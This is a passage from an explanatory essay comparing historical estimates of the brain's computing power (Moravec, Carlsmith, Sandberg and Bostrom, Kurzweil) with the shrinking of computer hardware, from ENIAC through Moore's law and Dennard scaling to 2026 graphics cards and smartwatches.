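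Physics sets a much higher limit. Under Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) summarises, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A brain or computer running on that power could not perform more operations a second than this if each operation erased at least one bit. Sandberg's 2016 paper on the brain's energy gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² because it uses a smaller value for the minimum energy. In 1976 Moravec used the same physics to estimate that the brain works at about a hundred-millionth of the maximum possible efficiency.

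### Levels of detail

All these estimates leave out most of what happens inside a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures for emulation include progressively more of that detail. The table shows five of the levels of detail that Carlsmith cites. The last column converts each figure into the equivalent number of Fugakus, a billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer that performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

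| What the program follows | FLOP/s | Fugaku computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | a four-hundredth of one |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2.5 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each cell | 10²⁵ | 25 million |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2.5 billion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a workshop on brain emulation which level of detail would be enough. Most expected it to lie between the spikes of single neurons and the chemistry of each cell. The computing power required varies by seven powers of ten across that range. The participants were also not a random sample of neuroscientists.

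The figures are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the figure for spikes doesn't match the method used in the rest of the table. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by ten operations each and 1,000 steps a second gives 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸.

Bostrom made a similar slip in his later figure for a detailed simulation. In a 2005 postscript to his article, he scaled up from a planned simulation of 10,000 neurons on a computer performing 22.8 trillion FLOP/s, and arrived at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But he had put the brain at 10¹¹ neurons in the article, ten million times as many as in the simulation, so the total should be about 2 × 10²⁰. Both totals are at least a hundred times his 1998 estimate, because the new simulation would model the shape of each neuron and the channels in its membrane.

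### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried to work out how much of this detail a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks. He argued that what happens inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. He then added up the computation needed to pass signals across synapses, determine when each neuron fires, and learn.

For the synapses, Carlsmith multiplied his 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second by one to about 100 operations per signal. One is enough if a signal just adds a fixed amount to the next cell's voltage. The higher figure allows for a signal's effect rising and fading over several milliseconds. The arithmetic need not be very exact, since estimates of how finely a neuron can distinguish voltages come to only six or seven bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough, instead of the standard 32-bit floating-point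 numbers.

The computing power needed to calculate when neurons fire depends on the mathematical model used. A simple model that still reproduces many kinds of firing pattern needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10,000 operations a second for each of 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had the impression that many specialists with a view on the matter would consider even those equations unnecessarily detailed for this purpose.

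Learning might double the total. Training an artificial neural network by the usual method takes about twice as much computation per step as running it, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a similar figure for the brain. Lennie found that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which gives this estimate some support because less than half is left for learning. Some proposed learning rules would need far more computation, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

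He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s was a plausible range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Neuroscientists have few ways of testing such numbers, because they don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Engineers already understood the chip, and Jonas and Kording could observe and alter every part of it. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

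### Whether the retina can stand for the cortex

Moravec's method assumes that a gram of cortex does about as much computing as a gram of retina. He acknowledged in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that scaling up by weight was risky. Most neurons in the retina are small, have short connections, and respond with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes. Neurons in the cortex are larger and have thousands of synapses each. If the amount of computing depends on the number of synapses, a count of neurons understates the cortex's share.

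Bostrom defended the method on evolutionary grounds. Finding edges is a basic task that animals have performed for a very long time, so he expected the retina to be at least as efficient as the cortex. A programmer should then find at least as much waste to remove in the cortex as in the retina. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec replied that neurons in the rest of the brain seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system.

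Both replies concern how hard the neurons work. Neither addresses the problem that a programmer can remove waste only after finding out what a circuit does. Bostrom accepted this and wrote that too little was known about the cortex in 1998 to simulate it that efficiently. Even the retina does more than detect edges and movement, so a program that does only those two things needs less computing power than one that replaces the whole retina. Carlsmith gave the retina method little weight for these reasons, and noted that some newer models of retinal neurons, built from deep neural networks, imply higher estimates.

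Later comparisons have used more of the brain than the retina. Eric Drexler (2019) compared programs that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate languages with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match a whole brain. This method still requires guessing what fraction of the brain each task uses, and the programs could do only part of what a person does with an image or a sentence.

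### How much one neuron computes

Research on single cells challenged the low estimates more seriously. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this accurately. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer did nearly as well. These receptors stay open for a relatively long time and respond to voltage, so signals that arrive near each other on the same branch of the neuron can affect one another.

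A deep network that predicts the activity of one neuron has millions of adjustable weights. Suppose it needs ten million operations to predict each millisecond of activity, or 10¹⁰ a second. If each of the brain's hundred billion neurons needed its own network, the total would be 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure and close to the limit that Landauer's principle sets for 20 watts.

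Imitating a neuron may take less computation than the deep network uses. Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial neuron with a set of slowly fading internal memories, and it matched the same cell model with fewer than ten thousand adjustable weights. If each weight takes part in about one operation per millisecond, each neuron requires about 10⁷ operations a second, and the brain 10¹⁸. That is a thousandth of the estimate based on the deep network, but still a thousand times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

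It is also unclear how much of the cell's behaviour the brain uses. Random inputs can bring out responses that rarely matter in a living animal, and the neuron in the study was itself a computer model. Carlsmith, who had seen an earlier version of the study, considered it the only positive evidence he knew of that computation in a neuron's branches might change the estimate dramatically. He still kept 10¹⁷ as the upper end of his range, partly because artificial networks of very simple units had been so successful. Those networks show that simple units can perform many of the brain's tasks, but replacing each neuron in a particular brain with one simple unit might still not produce the same behaviour.

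### Whether the estimates rose or fell

Differences in the assumed number of neurons explain little of the change in these estimates over time. Moravec used 40 billion in 1976 and 100 billion in 1998. In the 1980s *The Brain and the Computer* gave a range of 10 billion to a trillion, and the modern count of 86 billion is well within it.

Von Neumann's figures of 1948 imply that the brain performs at most 2 × 10¹² operations a second, if each response of a nerve cell counts as one operation, though he never gave such a speed. He put the number of nerve cells at 10 billion and thought that each could respond at most 200 times a second.

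| Year | Estimate | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | von Neumann, implied | 2 × 10¹² |
| 1976 | Moravec, a million PDP-10s | 10¹² |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10¹³ |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10¹⁴ |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, for emulation | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| 2026 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ |

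While the hardware shrank, the estimates generally rose, mainly because writers began to count synapses as well as neurons, and then to allow for more of what happens inside each cell. The rise was not steady. Carlsmith's range is lower than the workshop's, mostly because he estimated what it takes to perform the brain's tasks, while the workshop estimated what it takes to copy a brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopted 10¹⁶ in 2026, the same figure Merkle got from synapses in 1989.

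If computers had not improved after 1976, matching a higher estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second would have taken ten billion PDP-10s, one for each neuron McCulloch had counted, instead of Moravec's million.

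## How forecasts and popular accounts reached the wristwatch, 1979 to the 2000s

While Moravec and others counted operations, popular writers kept counting parts and comparing each generation of hardware to an everyday object. Readers can easily confuse these writers' claims about hardware then on sale with forecasts, because people often repeat forecasts without their dates.

### From a city to a television set

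Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist, probably gave the best-known series of size comparisons in *The Mighty Micro* (1979), from a city down to household goods. The exact objects and dates in his series are uncertain. Reason's *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, a review of the American edition, *The Micro Millennium*, summarises his wider argument that cheap microprocessors would amplify brain power as the steam engine had amplified muscle power.

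A series of this kind makes sense only if every object has the same number of parts. The table uses 10 billion throughout, based on McCulloch's one part per nerve cell. The last two rows assume memory chips, which have one transistor per bit, packed together with no room for boards or wiring.

| Year | Hardware | Volume of 10 billion parts | Comparable object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | ENIAC's cabinets | 32 million m³ | 30 Empire State Buildings |
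| 1962 | Densest electronics | 280 m³ | a small house |
| 1970 | Packaged chips of 1,000 transistors | 4 m³ | the inside of a small van |
| 1980 | 64-kilobit memory chips | 59 litres | a portable television |
| 1990 | 4-megabit memory chips | 1.1 litres | slightly less than a brain |

It is therefore fair to say that a computer to match the brain shrank from the size of a city to that of a household object between 1948 and 1980, if each part stands for one neuron. With one transistor for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the memory chips of 1980 would have taken up 590 cubic metres, the volume of two small houses.

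In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), the astronomer Robert Jastrow also started by comparing a computer to a city. According to the palaeontologist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982, Jastrow held that a vacuum-tube machine would have to be several times larger than New York just to match an australopithecine, an early relative of humans with a brain about a third the size of ours. At the AN/FSQ-7's floor space per tube, a machine with one tube per australopithecine neuron would cover only about a twentieth of New York City. A machine three times the city's size would need about 60 tubes per neuron, so Jastrow either counted more than one switch per neuron or exaggerated.

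Jastrow also claimed that silicon chips would soon give computers human capacity at human size. That happened in about 1990, if one part is counted as equal to one neuron. He thought size had been the main obstacle, and his reviewer agreed that a large enough increase in circuits and connections might produce something like insight.

Pask and Curran (1982) wrote in *Micro Man* that computers were limited because their architecture handles one thing at a time and because numbers and symbols cannot represent everything. They wanted machines, or networks of machines, that could work in other ways, and thought that computers able to think and converse like people were still a long way off. If they were right about these limits, making the same kind of computer smaller would not have been enough to make it think like a person.

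Other popular comparisons left out the brain and described only how much computers had shrunk. Time's *Big Dimwits and Little Geniuses* described ENIAC as filling a two-car garage and said that almost any home computer could now outperform it for a few hundred dollars. Evans wrote that if cars had improved as computers had, half a dozen Rolls-Royces would fit on a pinhead, which would make each car about 100 billion times smaller by volume. ENIAC's cabinets had roughly 20 billion times the volume of a bare 1971 microprocessor chip that almost matched its performance, so the pinhead is only a modest exaggeration if the chip counts as the whole computer. But a home computer with its keyboard and case took up about 10 litres, 1/6,500 of ENIAC's volume. A Rolls-Royce that had shrunk as much would be 28 centimetres long.

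The magazine cs4fn repeats a later claim that a musical greeting card of the early 1990s had more computing power than the whole planet had in the early 1950s. The comparison is hardly fair, because the card's chip only plays one stored tune and cannot run a program. Someone who half remembered the claim might well have pictured a computer as big as a planet, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

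Evans's forecast about storage is easier to check, and it was right. According to the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1980 Edition)*, he expected an entire library to fit into the space of one book by 2001. That year, a desktop computer's hard drive was about the size of a thick paperback and could store around 100 gigabytes, enough for the text of 200,000 novels. His predictions of a 20-hour working week and retirement at fifty have not come true.

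### How a trend becomes a date

A dated forecast needs a figure for the brain, the speed of a current machine and the time it takes for that speed to double:

> year = starting year + doubling time × log₂ (speed of brain ÷ speed of current machine)

In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. A fast desktop computer then ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so the gap was a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. Moravec wrote that computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. The forecast of when a desktop would match the brain depends on which of these rates continues.

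| Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 | 2015 |
| 18 months | 25 | 2023 |
| 2 years | 33 | 2031 |

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the human brain in the 2020s, which is consistent with computing power doubling about every 18 months. If the brain were ten times as powerful as he thought, the date would be only five years later at that rate, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

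Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. He then estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second. By that measure, both predictions came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could match it. In his later forecast, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold but still brought the date forward, because computers had begun to improve faster.

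Kurzweil's 1992 forecast assumed much faster progress. The Ricoh neural computer was about 150 million times slower than his figure for the brain, a gap of 27 doublings. If its speed doubled every 18 months, the machine would catch up in 2033. But Kurzweil argued that both the number of computing elements and the speed of each one doubled every 18 months, so a neural computer would become four times as powerful in that time and catch up in 2012. His evidence was a new Ricoh model 12 times as fast as the one from two years before. That is even faster than his rule predicts, but it is only one pair of machines from one company.

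He assumed that memory would double only once every 18 months, so he did not expect a personal computer to store the brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic values until 2019. At that rate, memory would double 14 more times by 2040, giving enough for about 16,000 brains. This is close to his prediction that a personal computer would simulate a "society of 10,000 brains" that year.

Kurzweil had changed his method by the time he wrote in Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He said that computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match one human brain in about 2020, a thousand brains by 2030 and ten billion by 2050. The computer equal to one brain was still about 20 years away, as it had been in the 1992 forecast.

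Partisan Review prints his brain figure as "twenty million MIPs", a misprint that would lead readers to expect the machine ten years too soon. The product he describes, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is twenty billion MIPS, the figure that appears a few lines later.

He also said that computers were at least a million times simpler than the brain, a gap that one doubling a year would close by 2020. The real gap was probably larger. Pavlidis's *Blazing Speed* lists a PC with a 1.8-gigahertz Pentium, which went on sale in 2001, as doing a billion integer multiplications a second. That is 20 million times less than Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, and moves the date to about 2025. The same PC could do only 40 million decimal divisions a second, so using division instead of multiplication would add nearly five doublings to the forecast.

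Kurzweil defended the method by citing its record. He had used it to predict that a computer would take the world chess championship in 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. But chess was an easier case because players and programs have ratings, so programmers could measure how much stronger a program became when it searched further ahead. No such scale connects calculations per second with general intelligence.

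He and Jastrow both presented the rise of computers as a continuation of biological evolution. Jastrow's reviewer had already objected that computers do not breed, so a trend in the history of life does not show what an industry will do. The objection is sound, but it does not refute the forecasts, which rest on measured prices and speeds.

### Computers made of molecules

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler considered how small a computer could be if engineers could place every atom where they wanted. He concluded that a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage would fit in a box a thousandth of a millimetre wide, about the size of a bacterium.

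The design computes with sliding rods instead of electric currents. Each rod is about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) thick and has knobs along its side. A rod's position stands for 0 or 1. Where two rods cross, a knob on one can block the other from moving, so the second rod's position depends on the first's, as one relay's state depends on another's. Drexler chose moving parts because he could calculate their behaviour with some confidence, although he expected molecular electronics to be faster.

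In *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out a processor with a million of these crossings. It would occupy a cube 400 nanometres wide, carry out about a billion instructions a second and use 60 billionths of a watt. Reaching Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second would take 20 million such processors. Together with 100,000 of the bacterium-sized boxes for memory, they would make a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide, the size of a fine grain of sand and a billionth of the volume of a brain.

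The processors would use only 1.2 watts, but heat would be a serious problem in a grain that small. Its surface would have to shed about 16 watts per square millimetre, a quarter of what the Sun's surface gives off. A working machine would need to spread its processors out and run coolant between them.

Other writers of the period reached similar sizes. Hameroff (1987), in *Biomolecular Consciousness and NanoTechnology*, reported that Forrest Carter of the US Naval Research Laboratory envisaged 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ molecular switches per cubic centimetre. At one switch per synapse, the switches for 10¹⁵ synapses would fill a cubic centimetre at the lower density and a cubic millimetre at the higher.

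Hameroff himself thought the brain did far more computing than its synapses account for. He proposed that microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen a cell, process information too, and estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ of their subunits, each able to change state a billion times a second or more. That makes at least 10²³ changes a second, a billion times Moravec's 1998 figure. If he were right, computers would need another 30 doublings in power to match the brain, making Moravec's date 45 years later. There is little evidence that neurons compute this way, and Hameroff later decided that even this kind of processing could not explain consciousness.

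Memory could slow a molecular computer down, as it had slowed the machines of the 1950s. A 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, assumed mechanical processors a million times as fast as neurons and concluded that about 3 million of them would reach human speed. Electronic processors would be 100 times faster and only 50 times bigger, but the post predicted that they would lose this advantage waiting for data from molecular tape.

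The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that engineers could never assemble such machines atom by atom, because the fingers needed to move the atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules to order. Nobody has built a rod-logic processor, so Drexler's figures are estimates of what the laws of physics seem to allow and can't be used to predict when one might be built.

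### Looking for the wristwatch

The claim that a wristwatch-sized machine could match a brain has no firm source. The closest dated statement from named computer scientists is Bell and Gray's 1997 forecast that a wearable computer would have the brain's processing power and memory by 2047.

Watches were a symbol of small electronics long before that. Jastrow's reviewer began with a shop window on Fifth Avenue, where he saw watches that played baseball and beeped "Dixie". Reason's reviewer described the microprocessor as the brains of every digital watch. Some popular writer may have gone from that description to the idea of a watch-sized computer that matches the human brain.

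The claim is badly wrong as a description of hardware in the 2000s. A Gresham College lecture estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ synapse operations a second, and described IBM's ASCI Purple, then among the largest computers, as covering 830 square metres and weighing 200 tons. ASCI Purple could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so matching the lecture's figure for the brain would have taken a hundred of them, covering a dozen football pitches.

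The claim works much better as an extrapolation of the component count. In 2000 Kurzweil said that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, or about 176 in volume. At that rate, a machine with 10 billion parts that would have filled 32 million cubic metres of ENIAC cabinets in 1948 would have shrunk to the size of a wristwatch by 2003. Kurzweil did not make this calculation, but anyone who extended the old series of objects at his rate would have reached a watch in the same years that the claim was circulating.

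Real watches met the forecast only slightly late. The first Apple Watch, in 2015, had 8 gigabytes of storage. Even if each transistor holds three bits, that takes more than 20 billion transistors, twice McCulloch's count of nerve cells. Most of them only held a charge, and the watch was far less capable than a person.

A wristwatch is far larger than the physical limit on how small a computer matching the human brain could be. By Drexler's figures, about nine million of the sand-grain computers would fit in one, though they would give off 11 megawatts if they all ran at once.

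### The forecasts against the hardware of 2026

A desktop computer costing about $1,000 can include a GeForce RTX 5060, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for $299. The card does about 19 trillion ordinary floating-point operations a second, or 150 trillion on the 8-bit numbers that neural networks often use. The computer's main processor carries out roughly 100 billion instructions a second. Such a machine typically has 16 gigabytes of working memory and a terabyte of storage.

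| Forecast | Brain figure | $1,000 computer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, speed, 2020s | 10¹⁴ instructions a second | 1.5 times the figure on the graphics card, a thousandth on the main processor |
| Moravec, memory, 2020s | 10¹⁴ bytes | a hundredth in storage, a six-thousandth in working memory |
| Kurzweil, speed, 2020 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | about 1/130 on the graphics card |
| Kurzweil, memory, 2019 | 10¹⁴ synaptic values | the same as for Moravec, at one byte a value |

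Moravec's date for speed was right if a graphics card counts, as it would by the standard he applied to Deep Blue. A graphics card is fast only when it can do the same simple operation on many numbers at once, while his MIPS measured general-purpose computing. But he had credited Deep Blue's special chips with the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, although its general-purpose part managed only 1,000 MIPS. He also based his brain figure on how the retina filters images, a job that suits a graphics card very well.

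Kurzweil's forecast did not come true. A $1,000 computer would reach his figure for the brain in 2033 if its speed doubled every year from 2026, or in 2040 if it doubled every two years. Both men were too optimistic about memory.

A smartwatch is much further behind. Apple's 2025 watch has 64 gigabytes of storage, about a 1,600th of Moravec's figure. Its two-core processor carries out roughly 10 billion instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed he thought would match a brain. If processor speed doubled every two years, a watch would close that gap in the early 2050s, a few years after Bell and Gray's date. Counting the watch's circuits for running neural networks would bring the date forward.

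The storage alone would already fit in a watch. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 2 terabytes, so fifty would hold Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes in 8 cubic centimetres. They would cost around $10,000 or more, and reading them all in parallel, at 200 megabytes a second each, would take nearly three hours.

The power supply is harder to fit in a watch. A chip as efficient as the RTX 5060 would draw about 95 watts to perform 10¹⁴ operations a second. That would drain a smartwatch battery in less than a minute and make the watch too hot to wear.

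### Whether ability followed cheap hardware

Moravec also made the stronger claim in his 1998 paper that AI programs improve at about the rate that researchers get faster computers. McCarthy had argued in 1976 that good enough ideas could produce intelligence on the computers of the time.

The history of image recognition mostly supports Moravec. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network that identified objects in photographs far better than its rivals. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s. They trained it on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each and together did some 3 trillion operations a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Besides faster hardware, they had more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody in the 1980s could have collected.

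By 2025 and 2026, AI systems could write large programs and prove new theorems, but they mostly ran in data centres on processors costing tens of thousands of dollars each. The ability arrived before cheap machines could provide it. One copy of such a system may still need less speed than Moravec expected. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that is strong at mathematics and programming, has 671 billion adjustable weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of a word, which takes about 74 billion operations. At 50 fragments a second, it needs under 4 trillion operations a second, less than a twentieth of Moravec's figure.

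The weights fill about 670 gigabytes, more than 40 times the working memory of a $1,000 computer. Smaller models have narrowed this gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, reasons through problems step by step and can run in 16 gigabytes of memory.

Moravec's estimate left out the computation needed for learning. Training DeepSeek-R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a $1,000 computer running at 10¹⁴ operations a second a thousand years. Kurzweil noted in 1992 that a human brain also spends a couple of decades learning before it is ready for most useful tasks. A brain performs 6 × 10²² operations in twenty years by Moravec's figure, so the model used about fifty times as much computation to learn as a person does, though by Kurzweil's figure the person uses about four times as much as the model.

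## Why the hardware and the estimates shrank

Each vacuum tube in ENIAC took up about 70 cubic centimetres, not counting its socket. By 2005 a transistor took up less than a billionth of that, even with its share of the chip's case. Engineers first removed the things that made a tube large, then found that small transistors work better than large ones. Smaller hardware explains only part of the drop in estimates from a machine the size of the Moon to one the size of a wristwatch. Writers also changed their figures for the brain and began to describe machines that did not yet exist.

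### What made a tube large

A vacuum tube sends electrons from one piece of metal to another. Electrons don't leave metal easily, so a heater has to keep the cathode, the electrode that supplies them, red-hot to give some of them enough energy to escape. In the 6SN7, a tube that ENIAC used in large numbers, the heater alone took 3.8 watts whether or not the tube was switching, about half of the 7.5 watts ENIAC drew for each part.

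In air, the electrons would hit a gas molecule within about a thousandth of a millimetre, and oxygen would ruin the hot cathode, so the tube needs a vacuum inside a sealed glass bulb. It also needs a gap between the grid and the cathode, because the grid must be close to the cathode to control the electrons but must never touch it.

A transistor needs neither a heater nor a vacuum, because silicon with a trace of phosphorus in it contains electrons that move freely through the solid crystal at room temperature. In the field-effect transistor, the type in modern chips, the controlling electrode is the gate. It lies on a thin film of solid insulator, which holds it in place when the machine shakes. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the surface of the silicon below and lets current flow between two contacts.

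### Printing the parts and the wires together

The separate transistors of 1960 were still far larger than they had to be. A typical one came in a metal can of about 0.4 cubic centimetres, and nearly all of that volume was there to protect a speck of semiconductor and provide wires thick enough for a person to solder.

Photographic printing removed the separate cans and most of the soldering. The chip maker coats a slice of silicon with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a patterned mask, washes away part of the film and treats the silicon through the openings. Repeating this several times builds up the transistors, and another round shapes a layer of aluminium into the wires between them. One exposure prints every part in the pattern, so a thousand transistors take hardly more work than ten.

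In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), the head of research at Fairchild, explained that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of its case over more of them but also raises the chance that a flaw will ruin the chip. At any time, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore had seen it double roughly every year and expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the trend on five points from 1959 to 1964.

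The original form of Moore's law therefore described the cheapest way to make a component, not the smallest size that physics allows. Moore did check that the parts would fit. Fairchild could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need only a quarter of a square inch. He also said that an electronic wristwatch for telling the time "needs only a display to be feasible today".

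Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the 65,000-fold rise since 1959 into three factors:

> 20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × about 100 (better design) = about 65,000

Better design meant covering more of the chip with working parts and less with wiring and the strips that isolate the parts from each other. Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four this way, and expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by 1980. The 18-month figure that many later writers quote appears in neither statement. McGill University's *Computer trends* gives the law's doubling time as 18 months but notes that the original figure was 12.

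Moore was right that better design could do little more to increase density. McGill's table lists Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, with 2,250 transistors on 13.5 square millimetres and lines 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Each transistor therefore took up the area of about 60 squares one line-width across. A Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres with 90-nanometre lines, or about 110 squares for each transistor. Since the later chip used more squares per transistor, finer printing accounts for all of its gain in density.

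### Why smaller transistors were faster

Parts can be packed closely only if they don't overheat. Moore wrote in 1965 that a fast computer shrunk to the volume of its components alone would glow brightly. He expected chips to avoid this because they are flat, which puts a cooling surface close to every part, and because short wires take less power to drive.

The exact scaling rules came from IBM. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalled that in 1970 his department wanted a memory chip to replace fast magnetic drums and disks, at a thousandth of a cent per bit. This required transistors five times smaller than the ones they had. Robert Dennard, who worked for Critchlow, and Fritz Gaensslen calculated the effect of dividing every dimension and every voltage by the same number, k. They and four co-authors published the full account in 1974.

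| Quantity | Change when everything shrinks by k |
|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/k |
| Voltage and current | 1/k |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | 1/k |
| Time to switch | 1/k |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² |
| Energy per switching | 1/k³ |
| Circuits per unit of area | k² |

Each switching uses energy in proportion to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, which gives 1/k × 1/k² = 1/k³. The heat from each square millimetre follows, as the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out:

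> power per area = circuits per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = k² × 1/k × k × 1/k² = 1

With k = 5, a chip of the same size has 25 times as many circuits, runs five times as fast and gives off no more heat than before. Dennard's group tested the rules by shrinking a 20-volt transistor with a 5-micron channel to a 4-volt one with a 1-micron channel, and the smaller transistor followed the rules closely. When Dennard described the work at a conference in 1972, many in the audience laughed at his 20-nanometre-thick insulator. Many engineers then thought insulators could not be made much thinner than 100 nanometres.

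The industry did not follow the rules exactly. Chips had to work with older 5-volt parts, so makers shrank the transistors for at least 15 years without lowering the voltage, and the chips grew hotter. In the 1980s makers reduced the heat by switching to CMOS circuits, which use almost no power except while changing from 0 to 1 or back. The switch cut the power for a given computation by a factor of more than 30, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Voltages began to fall in the 1990s, but designers also raised clock rates faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that heat per unit of area rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

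### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a certain voltage, the threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The amount depends on temperature and threshold voltage, and making the transistor smaller does not make the electrons any cooler. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, equated a tenfold change in leakage with a change of about 0.1 volts in the threshold of a hot chip:

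> leakage current is proportional to 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ 0.1 volts)

Lowering a transistor's threshold voltage from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies its leakage by a hundred. Raising the threshold slows the transistor unless the supply voltage rises too. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that a chip does best when leakage uses about 30 percent as much energy as switching does. Designers had reached that balance by the early 2000s, so any further cut in voltage would have slowed the chips. Under the 1974 rules, a transistor with a 60-nanometre channel would have run on a quarter of a volt, but real ones ran on 1 to 1.2 volts.

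If transistors keep shrinking and speeding up by the factor k while the voltage stays fixed, the power per area rises by k² instead of staying constant. Dennard and his co-authors estimate a fourfold rise over two generations of chips. Processors were already close to the limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts and Horowitz (2014) at about 100 watts for a cheap, quiet cooler in an office. Clock rates stopped rising, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

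Transistors still kept shrinking. Nvidia's 2022 H100 processor has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, about 90 times the density of the 2004 Pentium. Its clock is slower, at about 2 billion ticks a second compared with the Pentium's 2.8 billion. It gives off 0.86 watts per square millimetre and the Pentium about 0.8, so heat per unit of area hardly changed in 18 years. Once clock rates stopped rising, transistor counts continued to grow without Dennard's rules, though more slowly. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that the counts could not have kept growing for decades without those rules because the chips would have melted, which is true as long as clock rates are rising.

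### What von Neumann missed

In 1948 von Neumann blamed materials for keeping machines large, because a tube's metal parts could shake together and weld. He missed how much difference a solid insulator would make. It keeps the parts from touching and can withstand a far stronger electric field.

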